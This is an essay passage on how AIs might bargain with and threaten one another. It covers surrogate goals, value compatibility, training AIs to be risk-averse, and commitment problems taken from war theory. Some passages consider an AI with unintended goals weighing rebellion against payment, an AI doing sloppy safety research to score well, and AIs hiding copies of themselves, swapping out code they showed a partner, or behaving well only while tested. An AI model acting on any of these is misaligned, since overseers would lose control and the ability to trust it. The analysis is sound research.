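Separate totals matter so much because a very large future would reach the limit on goods, after which more happiness could no longer make up for more suffering. Even on views that treat good and bad evenly, most of the value could disappear if threats took up a large share of resources. Threats can also do damage without anyone carrying them out, because people with good values may be less willing to use threats and so lose most of their resources to those who do.

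Forethought doesn't estimate how many threats AIs would carry out, and Moorhouse and MacAskill say they haven't investigated the subject closely. But they think it's worth trying hard to prevent such threats, even if that requires some sacrifice, because the damage could be very large on several of these views.

### Proposed remedies

An AI could refuse to give in to any threat. If everyone knew this, nobody would gain by threatening it. But if an opponent didn't know, or had already committed to carrying out its threat, refusing would bring about the threatened harm. The AI might also treat hard but honest bargaining as a threat and miss deals that would have helped both sides.

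A less confrontational idea is to give an AI a *surrogate goal*, an extra goal that draws threats away from what its principal cares about. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes a business owner, Bob, whose rival Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking him unless he leaves the local market. Bob can instruct his AI to care as much about stopping Alice from burning $100 of her own money as about stopping the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. She is as likely as before to get her way, but if she carries out the threat, Bob suffers no harm.

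Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could follow such an instruction. They prepared 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money, and measured how often a model gave in to each. The model was meant to treat both alike while still ignoring pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas.

Simply explaining the surrogate goal in a prompt worked poorly. Two other methods worked much better. One fine-tuned the model to respond to threats to burn money as it had responded to ordinary threats. The other used three steps, each with a fresh prompt: the model checked whether the scenario contained a threat to burn money, rewrote any such threat as an ordinary one, and then responded to the rewritten version without seeing the original. This three-step method had the fewest side effects, whereas fine-tuning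 and the simple prompt sometimes changed the model's behaviour in unrelated situations.

The results are encouraging but limited. The fine-tuning experiments used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old, and the scenarios didn't include an opponent who could adapt. Without special instructions, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to ordinary ones. A surrogate goal works only if Alice believes Bob's AI has it. Even then, she has no reason to prefer burning money to attacking Bob. Bob could make his AI less willing to give in to ordinary threats, but this might backfire if Alice failed to notice the surrogate goal.

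Surrogate goals are an example of a *safe Pareto improvement*, a change in how the parties act that leaves none of them worse off, whatever they would otherwise have done. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two parties who would by default go to war over territory. They can instruct their AIs to hold a lottery instead, in which each side's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war. A and B would then expect 0.8 and 0.2 from the lottery, instead of 0.7 and 0.1 from war.

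But the parties still have to agree on an improvement. DiGiovanni and colleagues consider two AI assistants scheduling a meeting in one of three slots. The first slot is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, the second reverses these values, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, the meeting doesn't happen and both principals get 0. Each assistant may insist on its principal's favourite because it expects the other to yield. If the assistants can read each other's code, they can foresee this failure and switch to the third slot.

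DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, each party will be willing to renegotiate far enough to guarantee itself at least the lowest payoff it gets in any Pareto-optimal outcome. In the scheduling example, that payoff is 1. But when A and B divide their resources, it is 0 for each, because the outcomes where one of them takes everything are Pareto-optimal. So the guarantee would keep B from getting −0.3, but it wouldn't stop A from taking all the resources. The assumptions include that programs can read one another's code exactly, and that nobody will punish a program for being willing to renegotiate.

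Neither remedy prevents an AI from gaining by threats. Surrogate goals preserve Alice's bargaining position so that she has no reason to object to them. They reduce the damage if bargaining fails, but Bob may still have to give up whatever Alice demands to reach a deal.

### What a fair combination would choose

A single AI that gave the welfarists and ecologists equal weight on Tomasik's 0-to-100 scale would choose a plan scoring 50 for the welfarists and 75 for the ecologists, however much power each side had. If power were evenly divided, the welfarists would do no better under this plan than by racing. If the ecologists had an 80% chance of winning the race, they would expect a score of 80 from it and would refuse the plan. Equal weight for the two groups isn't the only reasonable way to be fair, since one group may have many more members than the other. But any weights that ignore power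 can lead the stronger side to fight rather than accept the resulting plan.

Tomasik accepts that compromises are "necessarily weighted by power", even if this offends our sense of fairness. That is broadly right when the parties can fight, but power doesn't fully determine the split. A prefers a deal to fighting whenever the deal gives it more than 0.7, so a fair-minded mediator could raise B's share from 0.2 to almost 0.3. Raising it further would require changing what happens when talks fail.

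One possibility is to exclude threats when calculating the fallback. B would then bargain from what it could get if A left it alone, and A would gain nothing by threatening to push it down to −0.3. But it is hard to define leaving someone alone. Suppose the orchard town upstream says it will divert the river unless the wetland town pays. This is extortion if the towns share the water, but an ordinary offer if the orchard town owns it. Nash's rule can't settle this because it uses only the fallback numbers, not how the parties arrived at them. Laws that protected weak parties could settle who owns the water, but Forethought doubts that every group would accept a legal system that reliably prevented such threats.

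### Those with no one to bargain for them

People with no bargainer may get nothing, which is worse than the poor deal a weak bargainer gets. Suppose the two towns are dividing river water worth 1, and both would get 0 without a deal. Nash's rule, which maximises the product of the bargainers' gains, gives each town half and the fishing village nothing. If the village had its own AI and no deal could go ahead without its consent, each community would get a third, even though the villagers' needs are the same in both cases. When only the towns bargain, each also has a reason to split its AI into two bargainers, because that would raise its share from half to two-thirds.

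Some parties can't bargain. Forethought observes that people who suffered discrimination often made progress by protesting and organising, which chickens can't do. Future people can't complain about decisions that prevent them from existing. Developers might also design digital minds that never object to their treatment, whatever their condition. Bargaining AIs will take account of animals, future people, digital minds and humans without an AI only if a bargainer cares about them or needs something from them.

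Even then, how they are treated depends on how much power their supporters have. In Tomasik's example, the welfarists' score falls from 61 to 33 when their chance of winning falls from 50% to 20%, although the animals can suffer as much as before. A small group of supporters may still achieve a lot if helping takes few resources. Forethought suggests that a minority who cared about digital minds could trade with an indifferent majority to get digital minds treated well. The minority would do best if its values were *resource-compatible* with the majority's, meaning that the same resources could almost fully satisfy both.

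Having a supporter can also endanger a party. Alice has a reason to threaten Bob's animals only because Bob cares about them. If he refuses her demand and she carries out the threat, the animals suffer even though they had no part in the negotiation.

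## Which value systems can be satisfied together?

A weak party can still do well in a bargain if the stronger party can give it what it wants without losing much. The wetland town would hardly need a negotiator if it wanted only a single pond. But if both towns wanted all the river's water, even the best negotiators could only decide which town went without.

We can put a rough number on this. The measure below is an illustration and not an established one. Score each value system at 0 if it gets nothing it cares about, and let M be the most it could score in any possible outcome. The compatibility of a group, c, is the largest fraction such that some outcome gives every system at least c of its own maximum:

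c = max over outcomes o of [ min over systems i of uᵢ(o) / Mᵢ ].

In the valley, orchards on the slopes and wetlands on the flood plain give each town a score of 8 out of 10. No other plan or lottery gives both towns more, so c is 0.8. The table applies this measure to two systems that share a fixed stock of resources. A *linear* system's score rises in proportion to the resources devoted to what it values, so more resources always raise its score.

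| What the two systems want | Best arrangement | c |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the resources fully satisfies one system, and the other is linear | About 1% and 99% | 0.99 |
| Both are linear and want different things | Half each | 0.5 |
| Both are linear, but one product is worth 90% as much to each as its favourite | All resources go to that product | 0.9 |

Tossing a coin to decide which of two systems gets everything also gives each an expected score of at least half its maximum, provided that neither system's best outcome is worse than nothing by the other's standards. A c of 0.5 therefore means that the two can do no better by sharing the world than by tossing a coin for it. For n systems, the corresponding value of c is 1/n.

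The measure concerns what is possible, but powerful AIs might agree on something quite different. It also weights a value system the same whether one person or a billion people hold it.

### How much each system wants

Compatibility depends heavily on how many of the systems are linear. If ten systems each need 1% of the resources and an eleventh is linear, all eleven can reach about 91% of their maximum. If a twelfth system is also linear and wants something different from the eleventh, the share that all twelve can reach drops below 50%.

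Forethought gives the example of a future society in which most people have fairly ordinary ideas of a good world and a minority are total utilitarians, who want the largest possible sum of well-being. The majority could turn the Milky Way into the society it wants, and the utilitarians could have all the other reachable galaxies. Each group would get a future close to the best it could imagine. The two groups' values are resource-compatible, even though the utilitarians' galaxies might be of no use to the majority.

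The arrangement works only because the majority doesn't want the other galaxies. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people who care about resources on a cosmic scale are rare today and unusually likely to be altruists. But they think this may change, because very rich people may turn to whichever desires are hardest to satisfy, and AI advisers may persuade more people of linear views. A selfish desire on that scale, such as wanting a galaxy full of copies of oneself, is as hard to accommodate as a utilitarian's.

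### Whether they want the same things

Two linear value systems can both achieve a c above 0.5 if they value different resources. The forest and city AIs did so by swapping regions, which gave them 6 and 7 out of 10, respectively. A lottery that sometimes gave the forest AI both regions would raise c from 0.6 to about 0.64.

Forethought lists several differences that would still leave room for such trades in a very advanced society. One group might want rocky planets to live on, while another wants to preserve beautiful parts of the cosmos. One might care especially about our own solar system or want resources soon, while another doesn't mind where or when it gets them. Groups may also differ in how much risk they will accept. If nobody can tell whether aliens have already settled a distant galaxy, a cautious group could take a smaller share close to home and leave that galaxy to a group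 more willing to take the risk.

A *hybrid good* satisfies two value systems with the same resources. Forethought imagines some people who care only about bliss and others who care mainly about wisdom. They might create a society whose members are both very blissful and very wise, instead of dividing their resources between people who are blissful but foolish and people who are wise but miserable. For two linear value systems of equal standing, a hybrid is better than an even split if each system values it more than half as much as its own favourite use of the same resources.

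With more parties, the hybrid can be worth much less to each of them and still be an improvement. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves or with something that everybody values, such as flourishing civilisations. Suppose a galaxy of civilisations is worth only a thousandth as much to each person as a galaxy of their own simulations. If they all choose simulations, each gets the value of one galaxy of their own simulations. If they all build civilisations, each gets the value of a thousand. The measure c therefore rises from one in a million to one in a thousand.

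No individual owner has a selfish reason to make the switch, because an owner who devotes one more galaxy to civilisations gains a thousandth of what they give up. The owners would all have to agree to switch. Forethought tentatively concludes that spreading power fairly widely would help if the owners also became better at coordinating, because the more owners there are, the more they have to gain from such an agreement.

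Similar values aren't always easier to reconcile than different ones. In an example from *Convergence and Compromise*, the Forethought essay with the galaxy division, Annie and Bob both think worship matters most, but they worship different gods. Claudia cares mainly about the environment. Annie probably has more to gain from trading with Claudia than with Bob, because a forest that Claudia values might also hold Annie's shrines, whereas Annie and Bob agree that nobody can worship both gods at once. If Annie and Bob both value resources linearly, an even split again gives each of them 0.5 of the value they would get from having everything.

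The same difficulty could divide people who share a moral theory. Two classical utilitarians might agree that only pleasure matters but disagree about which experiences are most pleasant or which kinds of brain produce them with the fewest resources. Each would then regard most of the other's galaxies as wasted.

Values that are compatible today may not stay compatible as technology improves. Someone who thinks that pleasure makes a life go well and someone who thinks that getting what one wants does both favour curing diseases, and their values could be highly compatible for centuries while there are still diseases to cure. But Forethought suggests that, with enough control over what minds are like, the first might aim for undifferentiated bliss with hardly any desires, and the second would see little value in that.

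### Wishes about other people

So far, each system has cared only about what it gets for itself. Now suppose two people divide a stock of resources, and each also cares about the other's share. If each values the other's gain half as much as an equal gain of their own, an even split gives each 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. If each counts the other's gain as an equal loss, an even split gives each 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Neither can then get more than 0 without pushing the other below 0, so c is 0. A coin toss doesn't help, because losing it is now as bad as winning is good.

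Wishes about other people can cause trouble even when nobody means any harm. In 1970 Amartya Sen illustrated this with two men and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. One man, a prude, would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the other man read it. The other man, who is lewd, would enjoy reading it, but would get even more enjoyment from making the prude read it. The scores below are illustrative, but they match Sen's rankings.

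| Outcome | Prude | Lewd man |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads it | 10 | 0 |
| The prude reads it | 5 | 10 |
| The lewd man reads it | 0 | 5 |

Suppose each man may decide what he reads. The prude would rather nobody read the book than read it himself, so "nobody" should rank above "the prude". The lewd man would rather read it himself than have nobody read it, so "the lewd man" should rank above "nobody". But both men prefer "the prude" to "the lewd man". Each outcome therefore ranks below another, so none is best. In a result called the *liberal paradox*, Sen proved that no rule can work for every possible set of preferences, respect everybody's unanimous preferences, and give at least two people the final say over even one private matter each.

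The paradox is a problem for AIs that each serve one person. If the two men's AIs respect each man's right to choose his own reading, the lewd man reads the book and the prude scores 0. If the AIs bargain freely, they may agree that the prude will read the book, which he dislikes, to keep it from the lewd man. Both men would prefer this outcome, but someone would have to check that the prude was actually reading the book.

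Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, suggested a way to combine the two approaches in an online discussion with Dai in 2021. The AI would bargain on behalf of everybody alive when it was launched, in two rounds. In the first, it would strip each person's utility function of preferences about what the others experience. Write a person's utility as u(x, z, y), where x is that person's own experiences, z is everybody else's, and y is everything else in the world. The stripped version is

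D(x, z, y) = max over z′ of u(x, z′, y).

In the first round, the AI evaluates outcomes for each person as if everybody else were having the experiences that person would most like them to have, so nobody can gain by demanding that others live differently. The second round uses people's full utility functions, with the result of the first round as the fallback point.

In Sen's example, we can assume that each man's feelings about his own reading don't depend on what the other reads. In the first round, the prude then wants only to avoid reading the book and the lewd man wants only to read it, so the lewd man reads it. This gives the prude a score of 0 and the lewd man a score of 5. In the second round, both can gain 5 if the prude reads the book instead, and Nash's rule selects this outcome. So people start bargaining with control over their own lives, and give up some of it only if they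 gain by doing so.

This protects people from a hostile majority, but the first round also leaves out kind wishes. A man's wish that his sister should escape an abusive cult is ignored in that round if she has learned to want to stay. In the second round, he would have to trade something the cult's members wanted for her freedom. Another participant in the discussion raised the case of someone who wants an experience that includes a detailed simulation of another person suffering. Excluding wishes about others might not exclude this one, because it is also a wish about the person's own experiences. Kosoy hoped that further theory would solve the problem.

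People who don't yet exist don't count at either stage, except insofar as the present generation cares about them. Kosoy acknowledged that someone might create low-status people to lord it over them, and described this as bad but far better than human extinction.

### Separate worlds

Kosoy's proposal was meant to guarantee everyone something at least as good as a private utopia, isolated from others as much as they wished. The political philosopher Robert Nozick had defended a less extreme separation in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Under his *framework for utopia*, people may form whatever communities they like, with rules as strict as they like, as long as members may leave. A central authority stops communities from attacking one another.

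Nozick distinguished three kinds of utopian. Existential utopians want their kind of community to exist, but not necessarily everywhere. Missionary utopians want everybody to join, but would use only persuasion. Imperialistic utopians are willing to force people to join. Nozick's framework suits existential utopians well and missionary utopians well enough, but imperialistic utopians will oppose it whenever others disagree with them. So separation works best for people whose values were already fairly compatible.

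*Personal Universes* (Yampolskiy, 2019) takes separation much further, proposing to give each person their own simulated universe so that people's values don't have to be combined. A superintelligent AI would adjust each universe to suit its user, which assumes that AI can learn each person's values accurately. Users could visit one another or agree to share a universe, though a shared universe would suit each of them less well. They could "divorce" if the arrangement failed.

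Yampolskiy claims that this would be strictly better for every agent except those who want other agents to have less suitable universes. The exception should be much wider. Someone who wants nobody to be tortured anywhere won't be satisfied by a universe in which she never sees torture. In the same discussion with Kosoy, Dai noted that much of human life is competition for status, which is hard to do alone. Someone who wins may also want the rivals to have been real.

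Utilitarians may be the least satisfied. Dai guessed that, on a logarithmic scale, a world of private utopias would fall about midway between a universe of paperclips and the best possible future. If the best future were worth 10⁴⁰ and the paperclips 1, the midpoint would be worth 10²⁰. That is only 10⁻²⁰ of the best future's value, so a linear utilitarian would be almost as disappointed as with the paperclips. Kosoy replied that very few people are really utilitarians, and that most would gladly accept the bargain.

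Whether separation is fair to the people inside each world depends on whether they can leave. Nozick recognised that children are a hard case, because they haven't chosen their community and their parents may think it essential that they never hear of the alternatives. A community could last for generations because its members never learned that they were free to go. Adults may also lack the money or skills to live elsewhere.

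Yampolskiy's version makes leaving even harder. He suggests that users should probably forget that they live in a simulation, to avoid the distress of believing that nothing around them is real, but then they couldn't ask to return to the outside world.

The other inhabitants might not be safe either. Yampolskiy would let a user play a king or a malevolent actor, in a universe that doesn't have to be fair or free of suffering. He mentions that the other characters could be *philosophical zombies*, which behave like people but have no experiences, so cruelty to them would have no victims. But there is no reliable way to check that a convincing character is unconscious, and a sadist might insist on having conscious ones. Protecting conscious characters would require somebody to inspect private universes and overrule their owners, and then the users' values would no longer be the only ones that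 counted.

All these universes would also run on the same physical computers. Yampolskiy acknowledges that an AI would have to divide resources between the universes, and that people with extreme preferences might try to sabotage other universes or the outside world. He expects the outside world to become easier to secure once most people have left it. But whoever controlled the hardware would have power over everyone living in the universes.

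A commenter on *We ideally want to move reality closer to the efficient frontier*, another proposal for personal utopias, thought that a superintelligent AI could impose equal shares of computing power. This would suit people who need only a little computing power, but somebody has to decide who counts as a person. Yampolskiy suggests that copies of someone at different ages could each have a universe, so one person might claim many shares.

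Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined this problem in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021). Digital minds might reproduce as fast as somebody could buy computers to run them, which would strain any rule that gave each person an equal vote or a guaranteed income. Some might also get far more well-being than a human from the same resources, in which case a simple utilitarian calculation would favor giving them all the resources.

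Shulman and Bostrom compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to these digital minds, and giving 99.99% to the digital minds and 0.01% to humans. For a total utilitarian, the last option is about 99.99% as good as giving the digital minds everything. From an ordinary human point of view, it might be over 90% as good as keeping everything, because 0.01% of such a rich future would still be far more than humanity has today. On these figures, c is at least 0.9. But this estimate depends on people judging their wealth by what it can buy rather than by how it compares with their neighbours'.

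### Could training make AIs easy to satisfy?

Training may give developers some influence over how compatible an AI's values are with ours. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, proposes that they train AIs to value each extra dollar less than the one before. Such an AI would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. The ideal is a utility function of the form

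u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and α determines how quickly it has enough.

Suppose α is 0.01, and an AI with goals its developers never intended thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success. If it succeeds, the AI gets the universe and scores almost exactly 1, so rebellion has an expected utility of 0.5. The developers offer to pay it for cooperating, but it thinks there is only a 51% chance that they will keep their word. A payment of $394 is enough, because

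0.51 × (1 − e^(−3.94)) ≈ 0.5001.

With $394, the AI has about 98% of the utility it could get from wealth. If it discounts future income at 10% a year, a wage of about 10 cents a day is worth as much to it as the $394. An AI that valued resources linearly would demand more than half the universe.

The exact value of α isn't critical. If it were 10,000 times smaller, the payment would be about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which could still be a bargain for superintelligent labour. If α were very large, though, the AI might prefer stealing a few dollars with near certainty to waiting for a larger payment it didn't fully trust. With α at 0.01, an AI would still choose a 51% chance of $394 over a 99% chance of stealing $10.

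No payment is enough to persuade an AI to make a deal if it thinks its rebellion is more likely to succeed than the developers are to pay. Thornley and MacAskill accept this and hope to make deals with earlier, weaker AIs, which could reveal that they have unintended goals or help align later systems with what people want.

A small linear desire could also undo the benefit. Suppose the AI gains an extra billionth of a unit of utility per dollar, without limit. This is negligible at $394, but if a successful rebellion were worth $10 trillion, it would add 10,000 units, and at the same odds the AI would refuse any payment below about $9.8 trillion. So training would have to nearly eliminate the AI's desire for vast resources, and adding a modest desire on top wouldn't be enough. Thornley and MacAskill are cautiously optimistic about training for risk aversion, because many degrees of it would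 work and it is easy to reward accurately. They recommend that companies first measure how risk-averse their current AIs are.

Some unintended AI desires may already take few resources to satisfy. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues that developers should consider satisfying them, so long as the AI hasn't been caught behaving dangerously. The main example is an AI that largely wants to help but does sloppy safety research because it also wants to score well. If developers satisfied that desire, the AI might concentrate on doing the work properly. They would have to avoid making the AI less useful or giving it more ambitious unintended goals. Preventing such desires would still be better.

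These proposals mainly concern conflict between AIs and people. An AI content with 10 cents a day may still work hard for an owner who wants every galaxy. If the orchard town and the wetland town each had such an AI, the AIs would want very little for themselves, but the towns would want as much of the river as before.

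## What keeps a bargain between AIs in force?

Even AIs whose values are easy to satisfy together need an agreement that both sides will keep. The orchard town's AI might accept the slopes plan this year and take the flood plain next year, once it owns most of the pumps. Political scientists have long studied a similar problem, because states make agreements that no higher authority enforces.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, begins with a puzzle. War destroys things that both sides want, so there should be some deal that both prefer to fighting. When the two AIs divided resources worth 1, A had an 80% chance of winning a fight that would have cost each side 0.1. Both would therefore prefer any deal that gave A between 0.7 and 0.9. In general, if A wins with probability p and the costs are c_A and c_B, the shares for A that beat fighting run from

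p − c_A to p + c_B.

As long as fighting destroys things both sides value and neither side enjoys risk, such deals exist. An explanation of why they fought therefore has to show why they couldn't find one of these deals or couldn't trust it. It isn't enough to say that A wanted the resources badly or that there were no police to stop it. Fearon sets aside irrational leaders and leaders who make others bear the losses from their wars, though he thinks both matter. His two main explanations for fighting between rational parties are that they hide information from each other or can't commit to keeping a deal.

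### What each side hides

Suppose A doesn't know what a fight would cost B. A thinks there is a 75% chance that the cost is 0.1, in which case B would accept a share of 0.1, and a 25% chance that it is 0.02, in which case B would insist on 0.18. If A offers 0.18, it avoids a fight and keeps 0.82. If it offers 0.1, it expects 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.85, where 0.7 is its expected payoff from a fight. So A makes the lower offer and accepts a 25% risk of a fight.

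B can't remove the risk by announcing how much war would harm it, because it would claim the lower figure whether or not that was true. Fearon proves that, in a model much like this one, letting B speak first changes neither A's demand nor the risk of war, unless A chooses its demand partly at random.

A party may also lose its strength by revealing it. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan about an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and a plan that relied on it. Explaining the plan might have persuaded Russia to offer more, but it would also have helped Russia defeat it.

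AIs might avoid this trap. B could promise A a larger share if a neutral inspector confirmed A's secret advantage. But A would have to trust B to honor the promise and the inspector to keep the secret, and even admitting that it had a secret might help B guess what it was.

Powell (2006) points out in *War as a Commitment Problem* that hidden information is also a poor explanation for long wars. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, and by then the two sides usually understood each other's strength and tactics well. Sometimes learning more makes war more likely. By the summer of 1939, for example, the British government was increasingly confident that nothing it was willing to concede would satisfy Hitler. AIs that knew everything about each other might therefore still fight if they couldn't bind themselves to a deal.

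The political scientist Erik Gartzke objected in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. He compared explaining why a particular war broke out to explaining why a coin came up heads. If he is right, we may be able to identify AIs at risk of conflict but not predict which of their disputes will lead to it.

### A die that nobody has to honour

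Fearon allowed that war might in principle break out because a prize is hard to divide. Powell replies that the two sides can always replace the fight with a lottery that has the same odds, as in the earlier dispute over territory. But the loser may not accept the result. Powell compares this to arbitration, which is of little use if the losing side can still go to court.

In Dai's example, everyone knows that country A would conquer country B with probability 0.9, and that the war would cost each side $1 trillion. They could roll a ten-sided die instead and let A take over B unless the die landed on ten. But if A loses the roll, it can invade anyway. If B abides by the result and A doesn't, B's chance of losing its independence rises to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. B does better to fight at the start if it values its independence at more than $10 trillion. A could instead offer to pay B for its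 one-in-ten chance of surviving a war, but A could take the money back after the takeover.

The paperclip and staple AIs avoided this problem by giving up their power before they tossed the coin, so neither could fight over the result.

### When power is shifting

Now suppose A is growing stronger. Controlling everything is worth 1 in the present and 9 in the future, discounted to today's value. If B fights now, it has an even chance of winning all of this, but fighting reduces its payoff by 0.5. If B waits, it will be able to secure only 20% of the future's value.

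| What happens | Value to B |
|---|---|
| B fights now | 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 = 4.5 |
| A makes its best peaceful offer without a binding promise | 1 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.8 |
| A makes a binding promise to share everything equally | 0.5 × 10 = 5 |

In the second row, A gives B all of the present and B still prefers to fight. War is worse for A too. If it also reduces A's payoff by 0.5, A expects 4.5 from fighting, compared with 5 from the equal split. To keep the peace, A needs to give B the present and about 39% of the future. But once A is stronger, it will have no reason to leave B more than 20%, and both know this from the start.

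Fearon stresses that a declining party fights to avoid the peace it would have to accept once its rival had grown. B is in that position here, even though neither side has misjudged the other and B isn't afraid that A will attack it later.

Powell finds that the same condition explains several kinds of war: rational parties fight when power shifts by more than the war would waste. In the example, A can secure 4.5 by fighting today and 0.8 × 9 = 7.2 by waiting, a gain of 2.7, while a war would waste only 1 in total. If B could still secure 40% of the future, A would gain only 0.9 by waiting, and B would choose peace because it could get 1 + 0.4 × 9 = 4.6.

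This is a worry for bargains between AIs because their relative power may change quickly. German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of the Russian army, which took years, whereas a developer might put a better model on thousands of computers in a day. Fearon notes that the rising party can remedy the problem by giving away some of its new strength. European states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make matching gains, which reduced the rivals' reasons to attack. An AI might likewise hand over some of its new computing power.

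Concessions can cause trouble too, if they shift power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad, partly because the Finns expected him to use the advantage to demand more. Ceding computing power presents the same difficulty, since it is valuable in itself and also helps its owner in the next dispute. Such concessions are safer in small steps. Powell calculates that if war would destroy a fraction d of the total, a single concession must raise the other side's chance of winning by at least d/(1 − d) to make war certain. If war would destroy a fifth of the total, the threshold is 25 percentage points.

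The advantage of striking first can also rule out a stable peace. Fearon describes two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back. Both would rather live in peace than face a gunfight, but without a sheriff neither can promise not to shoot first. Suppose AIs A and B share some resources, and the winner of a fight would take them all. A wins with probability 0.95 if it attacks first and 0.65 if B does. If fighting leaves each side worse off by the equivalent of 0.1 of the resources, A will attack unless it has at least 0.85 of them, and B will attack unless A has at most 0.75, so no division prevents both from attacking. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves, but they reduce the number of deals that will hold. A cyberattack that disabled a rival AI before it could respond would give the attacker a large advantage, though hidden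 backups would reduce it.

Even a stable peace may cost too much to maintain. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the expense of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or dictatorship. Suppose power isn't shifting and A and B split everything equally, but each must spend 0.1 per period on defence. Over the whole future this costs each 1, so peace is worth 4 to each. A war is still worth 4.5 if the winner can stop spending on defence.

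The people who instruct an AI may also have their own reasons to fight. Powell considers a government that is more likely to stay in power after winning a war than after compromising. Suppose a compromise is worth 0.7 to a company and a fight is worth 0.64 on average. If the managers have a 50% chance of keeping control after a compromise and a 90% chance after a victory, they expect 0.35 from the compromise and about 0.58 from the fight. An AI aligned with the managers would fight, even though the company would do better on average by compromising.

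### Bargains that enforce themselves

Some agreements survive without an enforcer because the parties expect to deal with each other again. Suppose two AIs each get 3 in every round in which both keep a bargain. An AI that cheats gets 5 in that round, but the bargain then collapses and each gets 1 in every round afterwards. Let δ be the *discount factor*, the value today of one unit in the next round. Keeping the bargain forever is worth 3/(1 − δ), and cheating is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Keeping it is at least as good if

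3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which means δ ≥ 0.5.

With a factor of 0.9, keeping the bargain is worth 30 and cheating is worth 14, so the bargain looks very safe.

The bargain is much less safe if one AI may soon outgrow the other. Suppose that in each round there is only an even chance that they will still be equals in the next, and that once they aren't, the stronger one takes what it wants regardless of how the weaker one has behaved. Each AI then gives the next round of the bargain a weight of only 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, which is below the threshold. Over the rounds in which they remain equals, each can expect a total of about 5.5 from keeping the bargain and about 5.8 from cheating. What they expect after that is the same either way, so both have a reason to cheat now. With a discount factor of 0.9, the bargain holds only if the chance of remaining equals is at least 56% in each round.

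The gunslingers are the extreme case. As Fearon points out, no amount of repetition helps them, because a dead man can't retaliate.

Slow detection also weakens a bargain. If an AI can cheat for n rounds before the other notices, the condition becomes δⁿ ≥ 0.5. With δ = 0.9, cheating benefits the AI if discovery takes seven rounds, but not if it takes six.

AIs might deal with each other thousands of times a day. They would then discount the next deal very little, and power would rarely change hands between deals. That should make small, frequent trades fairly reliable. Frequent dealing helps much less with a single enormous prize, where one betrayal could be worth more than all the later deals together.

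### Binding an AI to its word

AIs that can't rely on repeated dealings need another way to bind themselves. One is the kind of merger Dai proposed, in which both AIs check a successor's design and then hand everything over to it. If A and B merge before A has grown, A's later gains belong to the successor, and A has no separate power with which to demand better terms. They could transfer their assets in small steps so that neither gained much by stopping halfway. Either could still hide a copy of itself or a data centre from the other, but the merger might still work if this reserve were too small to threaten the successor.

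AIs might also bind themselves by showing each other their code. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described games in which each player submits a program that can read the other's program before acting. Take the payoffs of 3, 5 and 1 again, with 0 for a player who keeps the bargain while the other cheats. Suppose both players submit the same program, which keeps the bargain if the other program is identical to it and cheats otherwise. Each player then gets 3, even if they never meet again. If one player submits anything else, the other's program cheats and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. Tennenholtz called such a pair of programs a *program equilibrium*.

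Requiring the two programs to be identical is fragile, because a single extra space in one makes them different. In 2014 Mihály Bárász, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others described programs that don't have to be identical. Each keeps the bargain if it can prove that the other will keep it too. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that both can find the proof they need, so they don't get stuck waiting for each other.

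Oesterheld proposed a simpler program in 2019. With a small probability, say 5%, it keeps the bargain without looking at the other program. Otherwise it simulates how the other program would act against it and does the same. The 5% chance stops two such programs from simulating each other forever, so they always keep the bargain with each other. A program that always cheats gets an average of only 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2 against one of them.

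Program equilibrium can support many deals, including very unequal ones, so the AIs still have to bargain over which to choose. The programs also have to stay in place. In the shifting-power example, A could show B a program that would share the future equally, then replace it once A was stronger.

The remaining possibility is an outside enforcer, which could, for example, hold a deposit that A would forfeit by breaking its promise. A would gain 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 by taking 80% of the future instead of half, so the deposit would have to be worth more than 2.7 to A and stay out of A's reach even after A had grown. Courts and police enforce many human agreements in a similar way, but an enforcer strong enough to restrain every AI would itself be dangerous if it served only some of them.

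### Can AIs trust what they read?

All these methods require an AI to know something about what it is dealing with. If A sends B its source code, B can't tell from the file alone that A is running it. A might run that program where B can see it and a different one elsewhere. Building a successor together is safer in this respect, as Dai argued, and the AIs can test the successor in a sealed environment. Special hardware could certify which program a computer is running, but both AIs would have to trust its maker.

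B may also learn very little from reading real code. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) contrasts two game-playing programs. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used explicit rules that people could inspect and explain. AlphaZero, which came later, started with only the rules of chess and learned by playing millions of games against itself, so its decisions were much harder to follow. Two AIs built like AlphaZero could exchange every number in their networks without learning how the other would act in a new situation, and they would struggle to prove anything about each other's behaviour. They could run simulations, but an AI that recognised the test might behave well only until it ended.

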